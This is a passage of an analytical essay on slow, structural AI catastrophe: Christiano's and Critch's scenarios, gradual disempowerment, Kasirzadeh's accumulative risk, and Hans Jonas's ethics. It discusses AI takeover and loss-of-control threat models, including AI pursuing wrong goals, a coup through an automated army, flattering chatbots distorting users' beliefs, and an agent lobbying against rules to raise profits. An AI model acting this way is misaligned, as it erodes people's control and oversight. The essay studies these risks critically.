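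At first people would notice the problems and choose better measures or ban the worst abuses. But as the systems became more complicated, Christiano thinks, people would no longer understand them well enough to do this. They would have to hand the repairs to AI too, which would again pursue something measurable. Eventually millions of systems pursuing simple goals would oppose large reforms. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. A country that stopped adopting AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

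Police forces have already gone through the first half of this process without AI. In 2014 inspectors found that forces in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them, partly because of pressure to meet targets. But the problem could still be found and corrected. A police officer had told Parliament about the practice, a separate national survey asked people directly whether they had been victims of crime, and forces later raised the share they recorded to over 90%. The case supports Christiano's claim that measures can stop tracking what they are meant to measure. Whether people would lose the ability to correct them is much less certain, and probably depends on whether they keep sources of information that the systems being checked can't influence.

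Christiano's story is also only partly a catastrophe through success. Each system achieves the target somebody gave it, but the target is wrong. Christiano also presents the scenario as what to expect if developers fail to make AI that tries to do what people want.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a future in which companies drift away from human needs. It starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that automate less begin to fall behind. Automated companies negotiate faster with each other than with people, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Eventually a group of them, in industries such as materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing,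 can supply all of its own needs. Critch calls this group a production web.

For a long time people would benefit from cheap goods, and from generous payments if they lost their jobs. In a later version of the story, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) stresses that the average quality of life improves in almost every country. But once the companies no longer needed human workers or customers, they would have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. They might use up farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air. By then people would depend on the companies for basic needs, so shutting them down could itself cause years of poverty and perhaps famine.

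Critch tells the story in several versions. Companies may automate managers or engineers first, and they may bypass the banks or the banks may automate too. Every version ends the same way because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

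The last step of the story is the hardest to accept, because the companies would presumably still have human shareholders, and a company that served them well could be as automated and efficient as one that didn't. Competition alone would therefore not separate companies from all human interests. Critch also assumes that the companies' real objectives lie in large, opaque networks whose early training rewarded productive business practices. That makes the production web partly a story about AI with the wrong goals, like Christiano's.

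The pace is also doubtful. One reader, who otherwise praised Critch's post highly, objected that it assumes companies always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may resist changes. This could give people more time, though the reader thought further work on the scenarios could answer most of the objection.

Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a real case of automated systems causing harm for which nobody in particular was responsible. Interactions between many companies' trading algorithms wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. Most prices recovered the same day. The recovery began after an automatic rule paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, so the case also shows that changing a market's rules can stop something that no single trader could. Critch and Russell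 model their remedy on food regulation. A diner can't taste the small amount of lead that would do harm over many years, but regulators can test for it.

### A class of risk or a way of looking

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) divides structural risks into three classes by cause. In "antecedent structural causes", existing norms or incentives make AI more dangerous, as when competition leads a company to release a system before testing it properly. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology changes society. Kilian's main example is social media algorithms that make people's politics more extreme. These two classes correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. Kilian adds a third class, "deleterious feedback loops". For instance, companies may neglect safety to stay ahead, while governments that fear rival states put more money into AI, which intensifies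 the companies' race.

The social media example is weaker than Kilian suggests. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no significant effect on political polarization. The experiment doesn't rule out slower effects, or effects on a whole society at once, but it shows how hard it can be to confirm a structural cause, even one that many people believe in.

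More recent frameworks divide the subject differently. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) derives risks from the principles that guide an institution. Markets, for example, tend to push costs onto outsiders, and states tend towards surveillance. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), which draws on Kilian, looks for mismatches between parts of the AI economy. One is that higher productivity doesn't automatically improve welfare, because the effect depends on institutions such as labour law. This variety is typical of the field. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and found that people often use the same word for different problems.

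Some researchers doubt that structural risks are a separate class. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) that "structural" is primarily a perspective, which people can apply to any risk. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident. If a company publishes a model to improve its reputation and somebody uses it to spread lies, that is misuse with a structural cause. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Kilian partly agrees, writing that structural risks may be clearer "as a perspective".

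Clarke and Whittlestone themselves give the best reply, that some risks require neither malice nor incompetence. They include the first part of Christiano's story, where competent people with good intentions hand over control because they would otherwise fall behind. The 100 firms are an even clearer case, since there is no malicious actor to restrain or faulty machine to repair. It therefore seems reasonable to speak of a class of mainly structural risks, though its boundaries are not sharp. Clarke later commented that even this class was unnecessary, and that it was enough to remember that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through all of them at once.

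How risks are labelled can affect which ones people work on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists structural risks as a common category alongside misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues use a similar list to decide what their safety plan should cover, and they leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create. That division of labour is sensible if someone else takes on the work. But competition also affects how carefully a developer guards against misuse and misalignment, which the plan does cover. Shah and colleagues warn that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety.

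## Gradual disempowerment: how people could lose influence step by step

Critch's production web becomes dangerous once companies no longer need human workers or customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this idea from companies to institutions in general. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without human participation, and that AI could end this dependence through many small, useful steps. People would gradually lose influence over their institutions, perhaps permanently.

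Christiano's and Critch's stories both rely partly on AI with the wrong goals, but this argument doesn't. People could lose influence even if each system did exactly what its owner asked and none sought power or conspired with others. The paper came out in January 2025, and a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

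### The six claims

| Claim | Role in the argument |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will. | Premise |
| 2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and also because the systems rely on human labour and thought. | Premise |
| 3. If the systems relied less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the systems might drift away from what people want. | Conclusion drawn from 1 and 2 |
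| 4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | Premise |
| 5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make another worse. | Premise |
| 6. If they drifted far enough, especially together, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe. | Final conclusion |

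Claim 3 describes what would happen if institutions relied less on people, but not whether they will. The argument therefore also requires a forecast that AI will be better or cheaper than people at most of the work institutions depend on, and that people will let AI do it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes part of this forecast explicit by adding to the fourth claim the point that AI may outcompete people for key roles.

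Anyone who has lived under a bad government may doubt claim 1. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the whole framework depends on institutions being aligned enough today for people to correct them, so overestimating that alignment would affect the rest of the argument. 80,000 Hours concedes that social systems produce wars and pollution, but points out that humanity has also become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The argument probably holds even if institutions treat many people badly, as long as they treat people better than they would if they had no use for them.

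### Being needed

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote for a party or buy one brand of shoes instead of another. Implicit alignment doesn't require anyone to intend it. A mining company has to pay enough for miners to turn up, and it loses money if too many fall ill, even if its managers care nothing about miners. A government that wants engineers has to build schools, and it can't easily stop the graduates from reading other things.

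Institutions also depend on human judgement. The people who carry out an order can object, delay or tell a journalist. The police officer who told Parliament about unrecorded crimes could do so because the police needed officers to record crimes. If software had done the recording, there might have been nobody to object.

Deliberate influence depends partly on being needed, which is the reason for claim 3, that both kinds of influence would weaken. Consumers' choices matter only as far as they have money, and most adults get their money from work. A government that ignored an election might face a general strike, but a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Votes and laws still have some force of their own, so losing one kind of influence need not completely remove the other.

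Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can directly observe how much of institutions' good behaviour it explains. States that live on oil revenue are the closest test, though an imperfect one.

### The economy

Companies pay wages, workers spend them, and companies then compete to make what workers want. The economy produces a great deal of food, housing and entertainment this way without anyone having to plan it. If AI did the work instead, more of the spending would come from companies and the owners of capital, and production would follow their demand.

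One reason to expect this is competition of the kind that trapped the 100 firms. Another is that AI models can be copied. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon, but once developers have trained an AI model, they can run as many copies as they have computers for. Employers in most countries also pay taxes on their workers' wages that they don't pay on software.

The expectation of AI can weaken human expertise before the AI arrives. A student who thinks that machines will do an accountant's job in ten years has less reason to study accounting, and a company has less reason to train one. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that removing junior jobs threatens the supply of new experts. Companies save money immediately, but beginners need those jobs to learn enough to check or replace the machines. With fewer skilled people available, AI then looks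 like an even better choice.

Economists usually reply that people can always find some work, even if machines are better at everything, because machines have limited time and are best used where their advantage is greatest, which leaves the rest to people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, accepts this in principle. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025, he says that employing a person also brings costs beyond the wage. Suppose an AI system does a task for $10. If checking a person's work and correcting the mistakes costs $7, the person can charge at most $3 to match the AI system. If the checking and correcting cost $12, the AI system is cheaper even if the person works for nothing.

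Duvenaud adds that employing people could come to seem wrong as well as expensive. Once machines performed surgery more safely than people, putting a human surgeon in charge would seem as irresponsible as letting a child operate. This pressure differs from competition and is harder to resent, because the patient would also prefer the machine.

A company that adopts AI may not notice until later that it has lost control. In an example from 80,000 Hours' guide, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. The board members would still have their votes, but overruling the AI would cost the company more every year.

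### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep or gain wealth but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. The following numbers only illustrate how wages could behave.

| Stage | Total output | Labour's share | Total wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
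| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Later | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Later still | 400 | 10% | 40 |

At the second stage workers earn as much as before, and they may live better if AI has made goods cheaper. But their wages now buy a fifth of output instead of three fifths, so companies have much less reason to care what they want. By the third stage labour's share of output has fallen to a sixth of its original level. Output would have to grow sixfold, to 600, to keep total wages at 60. It has grown less than that, so wages have fallen by a third.

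Even the last row doesn't necessarily show absolute disempowerment. If food, housing and energy cost half as much, wages of 40 would buy more of them than 60 once did. But if companies had bid up the price of land and electricity, 40 might not be enough to live on. The table also leaves out income from property. If the people earning these wages also owned all the AI companies, their total income would rise from 100 to 400, though they would depend much more on the courts to protect that income.

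Some economic theory supports the prediction that labour's share of income will fall. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all economically valuable work using computing power. As computing power grows, labour's share of income approaches zero, while wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. People could still earn enough to live on with a share near zero, because the rest of the economy becomes so much larger.

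Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as a historical comparison. It owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Some landowners did grow rich from coal under their fields or rents in growing cities, and landowners were still among Britain's richest men late in the nineteenth century. But the aristocracy still lost most of its power, including the House of Lords' veto in 1911, even though many aristocrats kept their houses. This is a good example of relative disempowerment, but it was hardly a catastrophe for humanity, since the people who gained power were also human.

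### Culture

The ideas, habits and stories that make up a culture spread by copying. Until recently people did all the copying, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, cultures could therefore evolve only in ways that kept people productive, and so alive. If machines did the work, and also made and passed on much of the culture, that limit would no longer apply.

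Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. The Shakers are a better example, because ordinary Cathars did marry and it took a crusade and an inquisition to destroy them. The Shakers required celibacy, depended on converts and adopted children, and dwindled from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today.

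Culture's need for human hosts only weakly limits how harmful it can be, though. Smoking spread around the world despite killing about half of the people who never quit, because it usually kills them after they have worked, had children and offered cigarettes to their friends. An idea's hosts only need to survive until they pass it on. AI would therefore loosen a limit that has always allowed a lot of harm.

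Duvenaud thinks the limit is already weaker, partly because richer societies can survive bad customs for longer. He expects AI to change culture in two further ways. Machines with their own points of view could develop norms among themselves, with little human involvement. People would also spend more time talking to machines and get more of their ideas through them. Whoever decided how a popular chatbot framed a controversy would have about as much influence as a national newspaper, and probably more.

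There is some evidence on how talking to AI affects individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including Duvenaud and his co-author Raymond Douglas, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to make value judgements or take actions that were not really their own. For example, some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

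Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than usual. A company that trains its AI to win approval might therefore make the problem worse while pleasing its customers. Such conversations also became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although this could reflect a change in who sent feedback. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

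These findings concern individual users, who could be misled even while people kept firm control of their institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could carry the problem from individuals to institutions. Such teams might outcompete people working alone, even if their work reflected the people's values less faithfully. Important work could then start to drift from human values before AI did it alone.

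### The state

Rulers need people to pay taxes, fight and run the administration, which gives even people without a vote some protection. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. They had the weapons to take the Russian parliament building, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could weaken each of these ties for reasons that seem good at the time. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' earnings. Robots that replace soldiers save lives, and software that decides benefit claims in minutes saves applicants months of waiting. But the government would then need fewer people who might refuse orders. In the interview Duvenaud says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He would worry more about a human government that didn't need people than about a machine government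 that did.

A government's need for its people has not always protected them. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth to a quarter of all Cambodians in less than four years, while relying on them to grow its rice. This undercuts Duvenaud's claim that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their populations, though he mentions Cambodia as the likely record. A government's need for people in general gives little protection to any particular person or group, and rulers can misjudge what they need. Duvenaud's point still has some force, since a government that needed nobody would lack even this weak reason to stop.

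Duvenaud also thinks competition between states has favoured freedom over the last two or three centuries. Governments that let people own property and direct their own lives grew faster and so became more powerful. If AI did the producing, this advantage would disappear, and freedom might even become a disadvantage. Most people can't block roads all day because they have jobs. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he expects governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse. He may overestimate how many unemployed people would protest, but a government could restrict everyone's rights out of fear of a minority.

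Elections wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Politicians could promise to keep humans in charge and then find they couldn't without falling behind other countries. Duvenaud expects whichever party wins to face much the same pressure, rather than one particular party taking over for good.

### How protecting one system can weaken another

The economy, government and culture could at first make up for failures in one another. If wages fell, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. If the government became unresponsive, citizens could use their money and shared culture to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because all three systems would be losing their ties to people at the same time.

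Losing influence in one area can cause people to lose it in others. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuading the public. Favourable laws and public opinion then let them replace more people, which brings in more money to spend. A government that wanted less opposition could also use AI to influence what citizens read, making it harder for them to agree on limits to its power.

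The other problem is that protecting one system shifts the burden to another. In the third row of the table, wages have fallen from 60 to 40. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and gives workers the missing 20. They have as much money as before, but a third of it now depends on a political decision that a later government could reverse. The government in turn depends on AI companies for the revenue. The payment solves the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state, even though the state now has less need of them.

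Duvenaud thinks politics would also become harsher if everyone lived on a fixed public budget. When most people produce wealth, one person can gain without another losing, but under a fixed budget each group could gain only at the expense of the rest. He compares this to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He admits that people might also band together to demand a larger budget for everyone, as pensioners sometimes do now.

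The same connections can work in people's favour. In many countries workers used the vote to win the right to form unions, and unions then helped them win more political influence. Claim 5 shows that a change in one system will probably spread to others, but not whether people will gain or lose influence as a result. That depends on whether people use the influence they still have to build protections before they need them, and on how fast AI erodes that influence.

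### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timescale for this outcome, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about the likelihood. 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview with Duvenaud defines "doom" as the destruction of much of what humanity values, and reports that he puts the chance of it by 2100 at 70–80%. That figure covers every cause, not only gradual disempowerment. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving without a long interruption. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption throughout the gradual accounts.

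A loss of influence does not have to be permanent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. The claims about wages, culture and the state mostly support the idea that people would lose influence. Mutual reinforcement gives some reason to expect that they could not restore it, but societies have recovered from bad governments that also controlled the economy and the press.

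The paper moves quickly from lost influence to possible extinction. Its main argument is that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to stay alive and well, and might be unable to keep that share without power. In the interview, Duvenaud describes how this could happen. At first, people might live in luxury for a long time despite having little power, because the machine economy could grow without taking anything they needed. An economy that doubled every five years would be about a thousand times larger after fifty years. Eventually some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, would become scarce.

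A family's acre of land could then power or house millions of digital minds instead, and the rest of society might come to see the family's way of life as "criminally decadent". The family could lose the land without anyone attacking them. Duvenaud points out that property taxes already push some old people out of large houses, and many economists consider this a good thing.

His interviewer objected that the Earth is a tiny part of what a spacefaring economy could use, so leaving it to people would mean giving up very little. Duvenaud replied that someone would have to be able to make and keep that promise. A united government can protect a forest next to a growing city, but if each landowner decides separately, whoever lives beside the last patch of trees has a strong reason to clear it. He seems right that an authority is needed, but this doesn't show that there would be none. Output could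 also grow faster than land use, so land might become scarce much later than the doubling suggests, or never.

Duvenaud himself says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would eventually lose even a small income from the machine economy. He also thinks a sudden event is the more likely ending. For example, a few people with administrator access to an automated army could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers. Gradual disempowerment would then have made possible an abrupt takeover, which the paper tries not to rely on in its argument.

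### Disputes over property and competition

If property rights held, people who owned shares in the machine economy would stay rich even if nobody wanted their labour. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (May 2025), Douglas wrote that he expected these rights not to hold by default, and complained that many models assume they will. Jan Kulveit, who led the original *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, made a broader complaint in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026). He argues that most economic models of a world with AGI are irrelevant or misleading because they change the numbers but keep the basic structure of society fixed.

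The complaint seems fair, because a model of how income divides between workers and the owners of computers assumes that the owners will keep their computers and can't establish that they will. But the complaint doesn't show that this assumption will fail. Property has survived many changes in who was productive, and retired people today keep their savings even though they no longer work. However, they live among younger relatives and voters who expect to retire too, which machines would not.

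Douglas also disagrees that the paper is mainly about competition. He argues that even a world government strong enough to regulate competition might not solve the whole problem. Its officials could still flatter superiors, build coalitions and buy votes, so influence could drift away from the public without any foreign rival. Technology can also make people act against their own interests without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do.

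He summarizes the task as aligning civilization "before it becomes much more powerful and ceases to need us". Giving individuals more power over institutions would be only part of this, because institutions also shape what individuals want. A healthy democracy, for example, has both a constitution and citizens who want to live under it. If AI changed what people wanted, they could vote for their own loss of influence even in a free election with an accurate count.

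These additions broaden the argument but make it harder to define precisely. One commenter on Douglas's post took the danger seriously and suggested remedies, but could not form a coherent picture of it that matched the paper. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, at least for military AI.

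Disempowerment can't be defined by how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost nothing important, and might be able to build things they never could before. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* instead proposes tracking how many humans belong to "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. This count could reveal a decline even if no single step looked alarming, but it would miss the lost influence of people who were still in the group but approved whatever the AI recommended.

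## Where Jonas and the AI accounts agree and where they part

AI could also cause a slow catastrophe through effects that everyone recognizes as harmful. Kasirzadeh describes this possibility in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). The first type is the familiar "decisive" one, an abrupt catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. Under the second, "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover from shocks, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

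### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and networked household devices run much of daily life. Propagandists have spread so many convincing fakes that rational public debate has become almost impossible. Criminals steal people's identities through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and link hacked devices into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make pathogens deadlier. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income.

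In the scenario, the trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Once-minor errors in AI systems grow worse in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The same attack might have caused only a terrible month in a healthier society, but here it may end civilization because the earlier harms have used up most of what people would have needed to recover.

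The step from a collapse to a permanent collapse is the weakest in the argument. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think that a collapse could be global, but not that it would last. World output was back above its 2019 level in 2021, and the connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines. Kasirzadeh claims only that the accumulative hypothesis is not inherently less plausible than the decisive one, and suggests testing it with computer simulations.

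### When nothing has to go wrong

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, mostly harms accumulate, whereas in Jonas's argument and in gradual disempowerment, benefits accumulate and the outcome can be catastrophic without any collapse. If criminals stopped misusing AI and engineers fixed every fault, the fakes, hacked refrigerators and cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's world of 2040 would disappear. But the six claims behind gradual disempowerment would be unaffected, and people would have even better reasons to hand their work over to AI.

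The distinction isn't absolute, since the mass unemployment Kasirzadeh describes comes from AI that does people's jobs well, and the surveillance systems do what governments want. Still, it matters in practice, because making AI agents more reliable reduces the risk of a perfect storm but may speed up gradual disempowerment.

In *Understanding the Digital Transformation*, the German philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald (2024) describes an intermediate case, "gradual disruptions", which build up slowly and do their damage at the end. The fan belt of an old car wears a little every day but works reliably until it snaps. Electronic payment could turn out similarly. It began as a convenient addition to cash, but as more people prefer it, cash may disappear and leave them no choice. If the internet then failed, nobody could buy food. Grunwald calls such total dependence a latent disruption.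 He argues that relying on these systems to work forever is the kind of bet Jonas ruled out, because everything is at stake. He thinks societies probably already depend completely on many digital systems, though he discusses only what could happen, not how likely it is.

In Grunwald's payment example, benefits accumulate as they do for Jonas, but the harm comes when something breaks, as it does for Kasirzadeh. People in a cashless society could also lose some independence even if the payment system never failed. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze accounts linked to truckers' protests in Ottawa. A federal court later ruled that the use of those powers was not justified. People with frozen accounts can still buy food with cash, but in a society without cash they would depend entirely on whoever controlled the payment system. That dependence is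 much closer to gradual disempowerment than a breakdown is. It is also partly reversible, since Sweden, where few people still use cash, now advises households to keep some at home.

Another of Grunwald's examples doesn't require a breakdown either. Competition could leave institutions so little time that they gradually stop weighing alternatives before they act. Each could justify this by pointing to a faster rival, much like the 100 firms that handed their decisions to AI.

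### Four accounts compared

Kasirzadeh does not cite Jonas, and Grunwald does not discuss gradual disempowerment. The comparison in the table is new, as is most of the argument after it about power, measurement and aims. Jonas's column involves the most interpretation because he never wrote about today's kind of AI.

| | Jonas | Structural accounts | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative hypothesis |
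| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What accumulates | Useful technologies and their remote effects | Choices that make sense for each actor | Useful transfers of work and judgement to AI | Smaller harms from AI |
| What drives it | Competition, dependence and faith in progress | Incentives, especially competition | AI that is better or cheaper than people | Harms that make each other worse |
| Does anyone fail? | Not necessarily | Sometimes, but nobody has to | Not necessarily | Usually, through misuse, faults or bad policy |
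| What is lost | Genuine human life | Depends on the case | Influence over institutions, and perhaps later survival | A functioning civilization |
| What would reveal it | Long-range forecasts and damage to nature | A risk that stays the same when one actor changes course | Institutions that no longer respond when people want something else | More frequent and more connected crises |

The structural accounts differ from the other three because they explain why people keep doing something dangerous but don't imply any particular ending. The railway timetables of 1914 may have contributed to a war, while in Critch's production web the same sort of pressure leads companies to stop serving people. A structural explanation can therefore be part of any of the other accounts, and Jonas's list of pressures already includes one.

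Jonas also had a broader idea of what people could lose. De Oliveira stresses Jonas's fear that technology, and biotechnology in particular, threatens the image of the human being. Engineers might try to perfect people without any settled idea of what a human being ought to be, even in a democracy where every vote still counted. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) combines a simpler lesson from Jonas, the duty to ensure that humanity continues, with Derek Parfit's work on reasoning about future people.

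Among readers of Jonas, Detlef Schwarting probably comes closest to describing gradual disempowerment, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German dissertation submitted in 2023. Schwarting argues that AI is a product of the Enlightenment that undermines Enlightenment values. In his view, people give up their autonomy to machines that can't be autonomous themselves, and fall back into what Kant called self-inflicted immaturity. They end up in a "realm without necessity", Jonas's phrase for a world in which nobody needs to work. But Schwarting is mostly concerned with whether people still think and judge for themselves, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns whether anyone has to listen to them. People could stop thinking for themselves and still hold political power, or lose that power while still thinking independently.

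### Too much power or too little

Jonas feared that humanity had become too powerful, whereas the danger described in the AI accounts is that it will become too weak. If both describe the same kind of process, they seem to require opposite remedies.

The two fears are compatible if they concern different kinds of power, since people can have enormous power to change the world but very little power to decide how it changes. Chiarello, in *Do poderio tecnológico ao dever de responsabilidade*, finds this mismatch central to the thought of both Jonas and Günther Anders, another German critic of technology. Jonas's second degree of power, in which people feel compelled to do whatever they can do, is one example. *Kartierung der Problemfelder und ethischer Kompass*, by Christoph Hubig, quotes a passage in which Jonas writes that technology dictates its use to its supposed owner, who merely carries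 out whatever has become possible.

Wojewoda (2025), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, applies Jonas to intelligent machines and finds something similar in the people who use them. The machines let people do more but separate them from the consequences, so people gradually stop thinking of their decisions as moral ones. Wojewoda's example is Lavender, a system that, according to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets even though it was wrong about 10% of the time. The army has denied that it lets AI identify militants. If the report is right, officers could order many more strikes than before while using much less judgement on each one.

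Jonas's idea of an advance that escapes its makers' control only partly reconciles the two fears. In his account, human beings still carry out the work. A trawler's crew may feel that they have no choice but to fish, but if every crew stopped, the fishing would stop. They lack an agreement to stop, or the willingness to accept the losses. In the later stages of gradual disempowerment, machines would do the work, so people could all agree to stop and accept the losses without making any difference.

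This powerlessness is deeper than the kind Jonas described, but his kind could lead to it. Firms and governments are roughly in the position of the trawler crews while AI still depends on people. They could stop handing over more decisions, but each has strong reasons to continue. If they continue long enough, they may lose the ability to stop.

The remedies can still conflict. Suppose an AI system ran the world's energy supply, cut emissions faster than any government had managed, and ignored voters who objected. Humanity would do less damage to nature but would also have less influence. Jonas might have been tempted, since in 1979 he reluctantly considered whether a well-meaning tyranny could impose the necessary sacrifices better than a democracy. But he also wrote, in a line Hubig quotes, that all statecraft is responsible for "the possibility of future statecraft". An AI government that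 people could never replace would violate that principle, even if it cut emissions.

Hubig doubts that people could gain Jonas's "power over power" if technology determines its own use, and suggests that they can only limit where it applies. Technology controls people through rewards they don't want to give up and disadvantages they fear, so institutions should make sure that people can opt out and still live and work. A law requiring shops to accept cash would be a small example. This seems a sensible response to the dependence Jonas described, but it assumes that institutions still answer to people, which they might not under gradual disempowerment.

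The difference also affects how much responsibility people have. Ngono (2024) argues that AI can't be responsible in Jonas's sense, and that its success therefore increases human responsibility. This is plausible as long as people can act on that responsibility. But Jonas thought responsibility grows with power, so people who had lost control of the economy would presumably be less responsible for what it did. The heaviest responsibility would then fall on the people who could have chosen differently before control was lost.

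### Damage that is hard to measure

Jonas's main example is damage to nature, much of which people can measure. For example, scientists have recorded carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. In *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the abstract of a 2019 lecture on what Jonas can teach the digital age, Grunwald points out that digital technology slowly affects things like democracy, social cohesion and how people see themselves. Most of these changes are hard to measure.

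Reassuring numbers can mislead people about nature too, as the good catches off Newfoundland did. But a survey that didn't rely on the fishing fleet's catches could reveal the decline in cod. Influence is harder to measure because it depends on what would happen if people wanted something else. Some offices have thermostats that aren't connected to anything. Employees who like the temperature will never find out, and some who don't may feel better after turning the dial. Similarly, incomes, life expectancy and satisfaction with public services could all rise in a country whose people no longer decided anything. They would find out only when they wanted something their institutions would not otherwise do, and they would have little reason to ask for such a change while those institutions served them well.

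The contrast depends partly on which examples one takes from Jonas. His worry about using drugs or electrodes to manage people is just as hard to quantify, and a school that managed its pupils this way might well report better exam results.

Late evidence is a bigger problem for the loss of human influence than for climate change. Grunwald relates gradual disruptions to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to change early, when people know least about its consequences. By the time they know more, they have built so much around it that it is hard to change. Climate change has followed this pattern, but governments can still tax fuel or close power stations now that the evidence is strong. If people were losing influence itself, conclusive evidence might arrive only after they had lost the means to act on it.

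### Technology with aims

The technologies Jonas wrote about have no aims. Other drivers, employers and town planners may make it hard to live without a car, but the car itself does nothing until someone drives it. An AI agent, by contrast, can pursue a goal and change its plan when someone gets in the way. For example, an agent instructed to increase a fishing company's profits could plan a lobbying campaign against a fishing quota.

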